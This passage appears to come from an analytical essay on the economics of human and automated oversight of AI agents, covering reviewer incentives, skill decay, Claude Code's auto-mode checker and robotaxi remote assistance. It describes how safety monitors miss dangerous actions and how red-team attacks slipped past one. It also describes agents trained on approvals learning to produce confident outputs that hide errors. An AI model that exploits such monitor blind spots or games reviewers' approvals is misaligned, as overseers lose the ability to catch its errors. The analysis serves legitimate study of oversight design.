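Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay depends linearly on accuracy, it must rise at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. Fining reviewers doesn't help, because pay in the model can't fall below zero. Under more elaborate rules, such as a bonus for a long run without errors, pay must still rise as p falls, but the proven minimum grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p for a risk-neutral reviewer. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the first minimum by 50 and the second by only 2.3, so a more elaborate contract might be much cheaper than linear pay.

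An article in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, lists three ways a rational firm might respond to the paradox. It could limit or delay its use of advanced AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or rely entirely on the AI and accept occasional failures. The last option is full autonomy, which the firm would adopt because human attention is too expensive, even though the AI is imperfect. The article also recommends AI that is predictably weak at certain tasks, so that people know where to look for mistakes.

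The model leaves out professional pride, reputation and the fear of losing a licence, which make some people check carefully even without a bonus. These motives were weak among the testers in Anthropic's study, which may be one reason they did so badly.

#### Planting errors on purpose

Yin and colleagues suggest a way to pay reviewers that doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. The firm plants known errors in a small share of the outputs and pays a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. If it plants an error in one output in 20 and pays $40 for each catch, checking earns the reviewer an average of $2 per output, however rarely the AI itself goes wrong. The firm pays about $2 per output for $2 worth of effort. It also learns the reviewer's catch rate, which is otherwise hard to measure.

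The method works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes because they look natural, but the firm needs a stock of them. Someone also has to make sure no planted error reaches a customer.

Planted errors solve the problem of motivation, but real errors remain just as rare. At an error rate of 0.1%, each real error still costs $2,000 to find, so the checks are worthwhile only if the average error would do more than $2,000 in damage.

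### Abrupt switches to blind delegation

The person who is supposed to check the agent is often the one who decided to use it. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker can do a task by hand or give it to an AI, with or without checking the result. Each worker picks the option with the best personal return, and small differences between workers can lead to completely different behaviour.

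In the paper's illustrative example, success gains the worker 8 units and failure loses 6, a difference of 14 units. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If a worker is so poor at spotting the AI's errors that checking isn't worth the effort, handing over the task lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points and the expected value by 1.4 units. This worker does every task by hand if that takes 1.3 units of effort, but hands over every task and checks none if it takes 1.5.

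The success rate therefore drops from 75% to 65% in one step, and a manager who expects standards to slip gradually gets no warning. The firm has 26 units at stake in each task, so it loses an average of 2.6 units per task and saves less than half a unit in effort.

For workers who are better at checking, effort declines more smoothly as the AI improves, but it still reaches zero earlier than the firm would want. For example, a worker might need 2.5 units of effort to do the task by hand and 1 unit for full checking. The first hundredth of that checking effort finds about a hundredth of the errors, and each error found is worth 8 units to the worker, after allowing for the effort of redoing the task and the chance of getting it wrong. By the break-even rule, this worker stops checking once the AI's failure rate falls below 12.5%, while the firm would want some checking until the rate fell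 to about 1.6%.

These exact thresholds mean little, because they come from invented values. But the model produces such thresholds whenever a worker bears less of the loss from an error than the firm does, as in most jobs, even if the worker isn't lazy, overconfident or tired. Huang and colleagues also find that a better AI can make the firm worse off by leading more workers to delegate without checking.

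### Reviewers who no longer do the work

A reviewer also has to know enough to recognise an error, and that skill fades without practice. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, calculates the share of cases that a person must work through, instead of just approving, to keep their skill constant:

**h = γ / (φπ + γ)**

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the speed at which people learn from its failures, and γ is the speed at which unused skill decays. The formula gives the point where learning, φπh, equals decay, γ(1 − h).

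For software development, Bauer assumes that the AI fails in 30% of cases and finds that people must work through 75% of all cases. This implies γ is 0.9 times φ. If the AI failed in only 10% of cases, the share people must work through would rise to 0.9/(0.1 + 0.9), or 90%. At a failure rate of 1%, it would be 99%. For radiology, with a failure rate of 10% and separate estimates of learning and decay, the share is 92%. Bauer calls this the **reliability paradox**, because a better AI requires more human practice.

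The paradox depends on the strong assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. A radiologist who reads an X-ray unaided presumably gets some practice whether or not the AI would have read it correctly. If people learned the same amount from every case they worked by hand, π would drop out of the formula and the software share would be about 47% at any failure rate. People would still need a lot of practice, but the amount would not increase as the AI improved.

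The 92% share describes how one reviewer's cases should be divided, not how much of all the work people must do. A hospital could let the AI read most scans alone and keep a small group of radiologists in practice by having them read the rest, but that group could then review only a small part of the AI's work.

The best-known evidence that skill fades this way comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures done without AI before and after doctors were exposed to AI assistance. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before exposure and 22.4% after, even though each had done more than 2,000 procedures. The study supports the concern but doesn't settle it, because it was observational, other researchers dispute that AI caused the fall, and the journal has published a correction.

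### Is the design of agents to blame?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept most of this evidence but draw a different conclusion. They argue that oversight fails largely because developers design agents around what the agent needs. The agent interrupts when it needs permission and presents long records of its steps in its own terms, which the user has to understand while doing another job. On this view, the 13.6% figure reflects a badly designed checkpoint more than what people can do.

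Their remedies include:

- having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's
- grouping related actions into one batch, so that the reviewer can judge them together
- leaving checks that need no judgment to software
- planting known errors, and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training
- watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same
- rotating people between tasks, including regular work without AI
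- keeping anyone who gains from approval out of the reviewer's role, and dropping output targets that reward haste

Some of the evidence fits this diagnosis. Users push back on plans far more than on single commands, which supports grouping decisions. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session supports breaks and rotation. Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent requires the user to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding.

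This is a position paper, though, and it doesn't test the remedies together. It acknowledges that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Most of the remedies also raise the cost of review. If a redesigned prompt triples the catch rate from 13.6% to 41% but takes 30 seconds to answer instead of ten, the break-even loss stays at about $1,230. Better design makes review cheaper overall only if the catch rate rises by a larger factor than the cost of each review, or if the person has to answer fewer prompts.

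Mitchell and colleagues also describe a risk that the break-even rule leaves out. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired reviewers will reward whatever is easy to approve, such as a confident summary that skips the awkward details. The agent's errors would become harder to catch over time. This seems plausible, but the paper presents it as a potential failure, not a measured one.

### Plans, samples and automated checks

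Reviewing plans uses human attention better than approving each command, since there are fewer decisions and people take them more seriously. But someone who reads an agent's plan may adopt the agent's judgment without noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work through a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

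Neither option was wrong, so these analysts weren't missing errors. The result is still a problem for plan review, because a reviewer who would have approved the opposite plan just as readily adds little independent judgment. A plan also doesn't guarantee what the agent will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions, which leaves them exposed if the agent departs from it.

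**Sampled audits** are cheaper still. A firm that audits a random 2% of outputs pays a fiftieth of the cost of reviewing them all, but finds at most 2% of the errors, often after the damage. Audits are mainly useful for measuring the error rate. If careful auditors find no errors in 3,000 outputs, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. At $2 per output, this audit has a one-time cost of $6,000, and the firm can use the result to judge whether it needs a checkpoint at all. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that agents can produce right outputs for wrong reasons, so auditors should also check how the agent got its result.

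Automated checks can examine every action, and they don't get tired. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes the company's version at the time. Actions that can't do much damage, such as reading files or editing code inside the project, go ahead without a check. For the rest, a second AI model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is told to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, it reviews the action again with longer reasoning before making the final decision.

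The quick stage alone missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous actions from real sessions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff to reduce interruptions.

The 17% is a rough figure because it is based on only 52 actions. These came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so people caught at least some of these errors while working on something that mattered to them. Anthropic concedes that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

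#### Shared blind spots

An AI checker may make the same mistakes as the agent, particularly when both run on models from the same developer, as they do in Claude Code. Two checks that each miss 11% of errors will together miss about 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 11% if they miss the same errors.

Anthropic reduces one form of this risk by hiding the agent's explanations from the checker, so the agent can't use them to win approval. The checker sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. In Anthropic's tests, showing the checker more of the session made it worse at catching dangerous actions. But hiding the explanations doesn't help if the agent and the checker misread the user's request in the same way.

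In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", which the checker took as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix these errors by rewriting the checker's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the gains.

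Other misses are easier to repair. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples and shared the ones that got through. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across Apollo's attacks, including those Anthropic had never seen. Each repair like this protects every user at once, while a firm has to train and motivate each human reviewer separately.

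A person has the clearest advantage when the agent has misread the user's consent, because only the user knows what they meant. The user can answer a prompt such as "Did you want to erase the shared history as well?" without having to spot a technical error in a long command. If the automated check handles everything else, these prompts are also rare enough that the user may read them.

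## When the human reviewer becomes the bottleneck

Even a reviewer who catches every error takes time, and that time doesn't shrink when the agent gets faster. Suppose a job takes a person 10 hours. An agent does it in 30 minutes and a person then reviews the result for an hour, so the job takes 1.5 hours and the gain is 6.7-fold. An infinitely fast agent would raise the gain only to 10-fold, because the hour of review would remain. Only less review raises it further:

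| Agent's time | Review time | Total | Gain over 10 hours by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 90 minutes | 6.7-fold |
| 3 minutes | 60 minutes | 63 minutes | 9.5-fold |
| 0 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 10-fold |
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 13.3-fold |
| 30 minutes | 0 | 30 minutes | 20-fold |
| 3 minutes | 0 | 3 minutes | 200-fold |

Human review also limits how much money the agent can save. If people earn $60 an hour, a job that takes ten hours by hand costs $600. With a $10 agent run and an hour of human review, it costs $70. If the price of the run falls to $1, the job still costs $61, compared with $1 without the review.

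The best economic argument for full autonomy is that as agents get faster and cheaper, human review takes up a larger share of the total time and cost, until removing it is the only large saving left.

### A large share of the bill

This arithmetic omits the losses that review prevents. The break-even rule for checks, p × q × L > c, doesn't depend on the agent's speed or price. Suppose 5% of jobs contain a harmful error (p), the reviewer catches 80% of those errors (q), each error costs $2,000 (L), and each review costs $60 (c). Review then prevents an average of $80 in losses per job, which is more than it costs. It is still worth its cost if the agent's price per job falls from $10 to $1, although review's share of the bill rises from 86% to 98%.

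Faster agents can raise c, however, if reviewers are scarce. If each job brings in $500 before wages and errors, and we ignore the small cost of the agent, an unreviewed job is worth $400 on average and a reviewed one $420. Suppose a firm has 100 jobs a day and one reviewer, who can check eight. If it ships only reviewed work, it makes $3,360 a day. Shipping the other 92 unreviewed would add $36,800.

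Hiring 12 more reviewers would be slightly better still, at about $42,000 a day in total. So review is a true bottleneck only when the firm can't hire, for example because few people understand the work. Such a firm has a strong reason to let most jobs through unchecked, and a stronger one if its rivals already do.

### Growth held back by human work

Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. In his model, a task consists of two sub-tasks, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. Machines can replace people in only the first sub-task under partial automation, and in both under full automation.

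A simplified version shows what happens under partial automation. Let M be the amount of machine work in the first sub-task and H the amount of human work in the second, both starting at 1:

**output = 1 / (0.5/M + 0.5/H)**

This is the formula for two steps that follow one another and take equal time at the start. With H fixed, more machine work has these effects:

| Machine work (M) | Output | Share of income that goes to people |
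|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 100% |

Until machines can do both sub-tasks, output can at most double, and people receive almost all of it because their work is the scarce part. Once machines can do both, output eventually grows as fast as machine work does, and people's share of income falls towards zero. In the simplest case, wages stay flat.

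Growiec illustrates the shift with Kodak, which employed about 145,000 people at its peak, and Instagram, which had a founding team of 15. His other example, the bookseller Borders losing to Amazon, is less convincing. He describes Amazon as delivering books "without any human input". Amazon had automated more of the work than Borders, but it still employs more than a million people, many of them in warehouses.

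The model also treats the human sub-task as essential, meaning that there is no output without it. Review usually isn't essential in that sense, because a firm can ship unreviewed code with some loss of reliability. The ceiling therefore applies to review only where a customer, a regulator or the firm itself insists on it.

#### How much the last tasks are worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, try to put numbers on the ceiling for the US economy. They call tasks "weak links" because total output is limited by whichever task is scarcest. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, output would be multiplied by

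**(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))**

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Any value below 1 makes every task essential, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They estimate that cognitive work a person could do remotely accounts for about a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity at all of that work would raise GDP by a little under 20%. The gain rises steeply with σ, reaching 50% at 0.5, and at 0.75 output more than triples.

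If σ is 0.3, automating 95% of tasks with unlimited productivity multiplies output by about 3.6. Automating the last 5% in the same way removes that limit. Most of the value of automation therefore comes from automating the last tasks, which seems to favour full automation.

The timing of that value is much less certain. If machines keep improving as fast as they have across US business, the model's growth paths look the same for the next 75 years whether or not 3% of tasks are never automated. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth explodes before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These estimates are preliminary. They rely on Jones and Tonetti's use of ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks firms automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

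Also, these results describe whole economies rather than single firms. A firm that removes its human reviewers still depends on suppliers, courts and customers who work at human speed, so it shouldn't expect explosive growth in its own output.

Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damage to one link can be very harmful, and a misused AI system could do that damage. This favours keeping some checks, because a reviewer who slows the chain down may also prevent such damage.

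### Why the remaining human step gains value

Growiec's model and the weak-link model measure how much of each task gets done, while the O-ring theory of production measures how well it gets done. The theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, multiplies the quality of all the steps together, so one bad step spoils the product.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker with a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks that machines don't do. In an invented example, a product needs two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it. Working alone, the worker gives each task half a day, and the product's quality is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Then a machine takes over one task at a quality of 0.4. The worker spends the whole day on the other, and the product's quality rises to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, even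 though the machine is worse at its task than the worker was.

Replacing the worker on the second task is much harder, because the worker now has all day for it. A machine with a quality of 0.5 would have matched the worker before, but now it would cut the product's quality to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, less than the worker achieved alone. If the first machine improves from 0.4 to 0.8, each hour the worker spends on the remaining task adds twice as much, so pay can rise under partial automation.

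All three models make the last human step valuable, but they imply different responses for a firm or an economy. In Growiec's model and in Jones and Tonetti's, the step is valuable because human work is scarce, and the remedy is a machine that can do it. In Gans and Goldfarb's, it is also valuable because a focused person does it well, so the firm should wait for a machine that does it nearly as well. Which response suits the review of agents' work depends on whether extra time improves the review. The approvals by tired reviewers described earlier suggest that it often doesn't, unless the firm also changes what the reviewer has to look at.

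#### The cost of interrupting a chain

Having a person do a step in the middle of a process can add work beyond the step itself. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can let AI do a chain of consecutive steps and have a person check only the final output. If a person does one of the middle steps, the chain splits in two, and each part needs its own check.

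Suppose a human check takes 15 minutes and the AI repeats its work until it passes. In a three-step process, the AI gets the first and last steps right 95% of the time and the middle step 80% of the time. A person can do the middle step by hand in 10 minutes. Considered alone, that step should go to the person, because checking the AI's attempts would take 19 minutes on average. But if the person does it, the whole process takes about 42 minutes of human time, including separate checks for the first and last steps. If the AI does all three steps and a person checks only the final result, the process takes about 21 minutes of human time.

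Demirer and colleagues find some support for this in data on how people use AI. AI does consecutive steps far more often than would happen by chance, and similar steps are more likely to go to AI when AI also does the neighbouring steps. But people might hand over whole blocks of work simply because it is convenient.

The model assumes that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking a short one, but people in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues confirmed shorter segments faster. The model also still has a person check the end of every chain, so it supports fewer checkpoints rather than none.

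*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, gives another reason partial automation can disappoint. Doing one task often makes people better at related ones. Workers may therefore keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, and the firm gains little until it automates the rest of the related tasks.

### One person, many agents

The 10-hour example has one person waiting for one agent and then checking everything. Firms can relax each of these conditions.

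Reviewers don't have to wait for the agent if they always have finished work to check. Each can then approve a job every hour, which is 10 times what one person produced by hand, and a faster agent wouldn't increase that output. Reviewers can also work in parallel. If four of them can split a job evenly, they finish in 15 minutes instead of an hour, though the firm still pays for an hour of work in total.

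Reviewing only some of the jobs, by sampling or escalation, saves more time. If a person checks one job in ten, review takes an average of six minutes per job, and each person's output rises 100-fold. If the agent passes on only the 5% of jobs that it flags as difficult, the average falls to three minutes and output rises 200-fold. But the agent does the other jobs with full autonomy, as Ng's hospital system does when it diagnoses X-rays alone, so defending partial automation this way means accepting full autonomy for most of the work.

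Escalation works well when problems are rare and quick to fix. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that inserted and soldered motor cables in a factory for just over five hours. Two of its 324 operations failed, and a person repaired each in about 47 seconds. The two repairs added only 0.5% to production time.

Paperwork is often less suitable for partial automation. Suppose a loan application has 20 conditions and software can settle each one 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, about 64% of applications will need a person for at least one condition. If that person must read the whole file to settle a single condition, automating the other 19 saves little time.

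Queues are another limit. Suppose jobs reach a reviewer at random and take an hour to check on average, with a lot of variation. By a standard queueing formula, the average time from arrival to approval is one hour divided by the share of time the reviewer is free. That average is two hours if the reviewer is busy half the time and 10 hours if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, which can be longer than doing the job by hand.

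Ten equally busy reviewers who share one queue take only about 1 hour 40 minutes. A large firm can therefore keep its reviewers busy without long delays, but a small team has to pay for idle time or accept slow approvals.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have organised human help this way. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The number of active cars per assistant is lower because not every vehicle is on the road at once, and Waymo keeps its exact ratio confidential.

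Those 70 people supported more than 400,000 rides a week, or at most about 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride. At an assumed $30 an hour, remote help would cost about 90 cents per ride, while a taxi driver who spent half an hour on each ride, including the drive to the pickup, would cost $15. Replacing the driver with remote help would therefore save 94% of the cost of driving labour, and removing the remote help would save only the other 6%.

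The Chinese robotaxi operator Pony.ai has increased the number of vehicles per remote safety worker from 20 to 30, according to *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The article lists this change and cheaper self-driving hardware as the main reasons the company's vehicles break even in Shenzhen and Guangzhou.

Waymo's fleet also grew, reaching about 4,000 vehicles by October. The company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At February's ratio, a fleet that size would need about 470 assistants on duty, but Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling.

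#### What the staff do

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Waymo's reply describes requests that range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The staff don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends a request when it encounters an ambiguous situation, keeps driving itself in the meantime, and can reject the advice. It usually resolves the situation before anyone responds. A separate team in the United States handles collisions, the police and towing.

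One person can help many cars largely because a late answer is rarely dangerous. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. A car that needed someone ready to take over within a second would need its own operator, and would save almost no labour even if it drove itself 99% of the time.

The human bottleneck remains, though. Zoox told Markey that if its remote staff are overloaded, it can bring in more of them, move sessions to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available.

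*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to say how often staff intervene, so it is hard to judge how heavily the cars rely on this help. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, while Waymo says its staff never drive. The help can also do harm. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The car was supposed to be able to reject bad advice, but it didn't.

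#### The rest of the workforce

Remote assistants are only a small part of the human work. In a 2024 study, Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston estimated that robotaxis would cut frontline taxi jobs by 57% to 76% (described in Salvador, 2026, *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*). People still clean and repair the cars, respond to problems on the road and answer customers. Labour remained a significant cost in their model, but the most important factors were how far each car drives in a year and how much of the time it is in use.

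By that measure, Waymo still has a lot of waste. It completed a record 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, but nearly half of its miles there carried no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Filling more of those miles would probably be worth far more to Waymo than eliminating its remote assistants.

### Too fast for approval, or fast enough already

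Some decisions leave no time for human approval. A signal takes a median of 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and a US assistance centre, or 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad, and the person there takes seconds to answer. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 44 feet every second, so Waymo leaves braking and swerving entirely to the car. The web advertisement in Ng's example also leaves no time for approval.

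Even when one action is too fast for a person to approve, other parts of the job can still include human approval. People can decide in advance where the system may operate and what it may do, and examine the results afterwards. Sometimes the firm can also slow the process down. For example, a bank can hold a suspicious transfer until the morning, and a robotaxi can pull over when its software can't handle a situation.

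In other work, finishing sooner has no value. If an agent works overnight and its user arrives at nine, the user gains nothing when it finishes at two instead of six. A report for Friday's meeting is no more useful if it is ready on Tuesday. In these cases, review still costs the firm wages, but the delay does no harm, so only half of the bottleneck argument applies.

The same thing happened with the factory robot. It cut one stage of production from about 319 seconds to between 160 and 176, nearly doubling that stage's capacity. But a whole motor takes about 3,200 seconds to make, so the estimated gain in overall output was only 4.7% to 5.2%. If the next stage still took motors at the old pace, a person could spend two minutes inspecting the soldering on each one without slowing production.

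## Unclear goals, exceptions and changing conditions

People who favour checkpoints also argue that these make a system more adaptable, because an agent works from the instructions it has, while a person can fill in what the instructions left out and notice when they no longer fit the situation. The size of this benefit depends on how incomplete the instructions are and whether the agent could fill the gaps itself.

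### Why instructions leave things out

People sometimes don't know what they want until they see a draft. A manager who asks for a summary of customer complaints may realise when she reads it that she also needs to know which complaints came from customers who later left.

In other cases, people could write down what they want, but doing so would cost too much. Suppose a firm handles 10,000 refund requests a year. Writing and testing a rule for one unusual kind of request costs $200, while having a person settle one costs $10. The rule recovers its cost within a year only if it settles at least 20 requests, or one in every 500 the firm receives.

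Rare cases can still add up to a lot of work. If there are 500 unusual kinds of request, and each comes up once in 5,000 requests, together they make up 10% of the total, or 1,000 out of 10,000 requests a year. Writing rules for all 500 kinds would cost $100,000, while having people settle those requests would cost $10,000 a year, so the rules would take ten years to pay for themselves.

Changing conditions make rules even less attractive. If the firm revises its terms every three months and has to rewrite its rules each time, a rule must settle 20 requests within a quarter to be worth writing. Only cases that come up at least once in 125 requests meet that threshold.

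Economists use the term "incomplete contract" for an agreement that leaves such cases open. Employment works this way, since employers don't list every task in advance but keep the right to decide as things come up. A checkpoint gives an agent's user a similar right.

Software adapts faster than people to a change that somebody has already noticed. A firm with new refund terms can update the instructions for every copy of its agent in minutes, while training 500 employees could take weeks. People have the advantage when the first sign of a change is something the agent has no access to, such as a phone call from an annoyed supplier.

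### Questions and approvals

A checkpoint that supplies missing information works differently from one that catches errors. Reviewers often catch few errors because they have to find them in work they didn't do. But when an agent asks which of two designs the user prefers, the user can often answer immediately.

Suppose the agent would guess a client's preference correctly 70% of the time, and a wrong guess wastes $100 of work. Asking saves $30 on average, so it is worthwhile if the interruption costs less than that. A more skilled agent won't necessarily guess better, because it can be good at building software without knowing what a particular client likes.

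Cheap agents weaken the case for asking. If redoing the work costs only $3, a question saves just 90 cents, so the agent should guess and show the user the result. The user still has to look at that result before it takes effect.

Instructions about which actions need approval can also be incomplete. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes users listing in advance the actions they want to approve, but it leaves open how an agent should recognise a consequential action that isn't on the list.

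### How people supervise Claude Code

The best data on what people do at these stops comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of real usage. The study combines the sample of nearly a million tool calls described at the start with records of Claude Code sessions, including 500,000 interruptions by users and 500,000 completed turns. A turn is the work the agent does from the user's message until it stops.

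Claude sorted the reasons for stopping into groups, of which these were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
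| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In 48% of its stops, the agent asked what the user preferred or meant. Users' most common reason for interrupting the agent was also to give it information.

Few interruptions are due to changed requirements, but people may still often discover what they want during the work. They can change their minds in their next message, after the agent has finished its turn, and the study doesn't count that as an interruption.

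People supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same range, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Users who approve every action can redirect the agent at an approval prompt, while those who have turned the prompts off have to interrupt it. Experienced users may also take on harder work that needs more correction. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

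On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This suggests that it has some sense of when it is unsure, but the study doesn't establish that its questions were necessary or came at the right moments.

Among the tool calls from customers' own software, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement appeared to fall from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, perhaps because approving each step is impractical when a task has many steps.

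These percentages have serious limits:

- When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude had sometimes seen human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower.
- Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review the work later, which would make the true share higher.
- The sample counts tool calls, so an agent that makes thousands of small edits carries far more weight than one that sends a single payment.
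- Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests rather than real work.
- The data covers one company's models, mostly in software engineering, where people can test the result before releasing it. In law or medicine, checking a result may take as much expertise as producing it.

#### What people contribute

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines the information people supplied in about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

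Among sessions involving similar kinds of work, 15% ended in verified success, such as passing tests, when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 28% to 33% when the user seemed at least intermediate. Expertise here means understanding the problem, so an accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if she tells the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce.

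A message from an expert user also led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Good information from a person can therefore let an agent run for longer between stops.

The link between expertise and success may be partly circular. A model rated both from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that went badly for some other reason could easily have made the user look less expert.

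### Too cautious, or about right?

Anthropic concludes from the February study that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, have made similar arguments. All three companies sell AI and gain if people use more of it.

The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Users may have been slowly learning to trust abilities the agent already had. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter from mid-January, possibly because many new users arrived.

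Anthropic also contrasts these turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The company acknowledges that the two numbers aren't comparable, because METR's figure is how long a person would need and Anthropic's is how long the agent ran. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but many requests are small and don't need hours of autonomy.

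An agent with a five-hour horizon may also need frequent checks. It succeeds on only half of five-hour tasks. Under the half-life model, it would be 90% reliable on tasks of about 45 minutes and 99% reliable on tasks of about four minutes. A user who can't accept a 50% failure rate has good reason to stop the agent for checks much more often than every five hours.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this as further evidence of an overhang. But the figures would look the same if the agent had improved and people had sensibly responded by intervening less. Telling the two explanations apart would require randomly assigning similar tasks to different levels of autonomy and comparing the full costs.

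The overhang argument is most convincing for the approval of individual actions. Since people caught so few dangerous commands in Anthropic's later test, users who switched off approval prompts probably gave up little protection. The argument is much weaker for questions about the goal, where the user contributes something the agent doesn't have.

### What firms allow

Firms are using more agents while keeping limits on them. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

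Survey results reported by the technology news site VentureBeat suggest that firms became sharply more cautious in the summer of 2026. In July, 75% of respondents at firms with autonomous agents said they let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were building towards this within a year. In August the figure was 56%, as Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

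So many firms probably didn't change their policies in one month. August's 140 respondents were self-selected readers and panel members, and they weren't the same people as in July. More of them had the final say on buying AI than in July, although the share also fell among such buyers, from 88% to 61%. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month, which also suggests that the two groups may have differed.

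The August answers are more useful for showing what firms were doing at the time. Among firms with agents, 32% already allowed some unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Many also had reason to distrust their tests, since 61% of firms that test before release had seen at least one agent or other AI feature pass and then cause a failure that reached customers within the past year.

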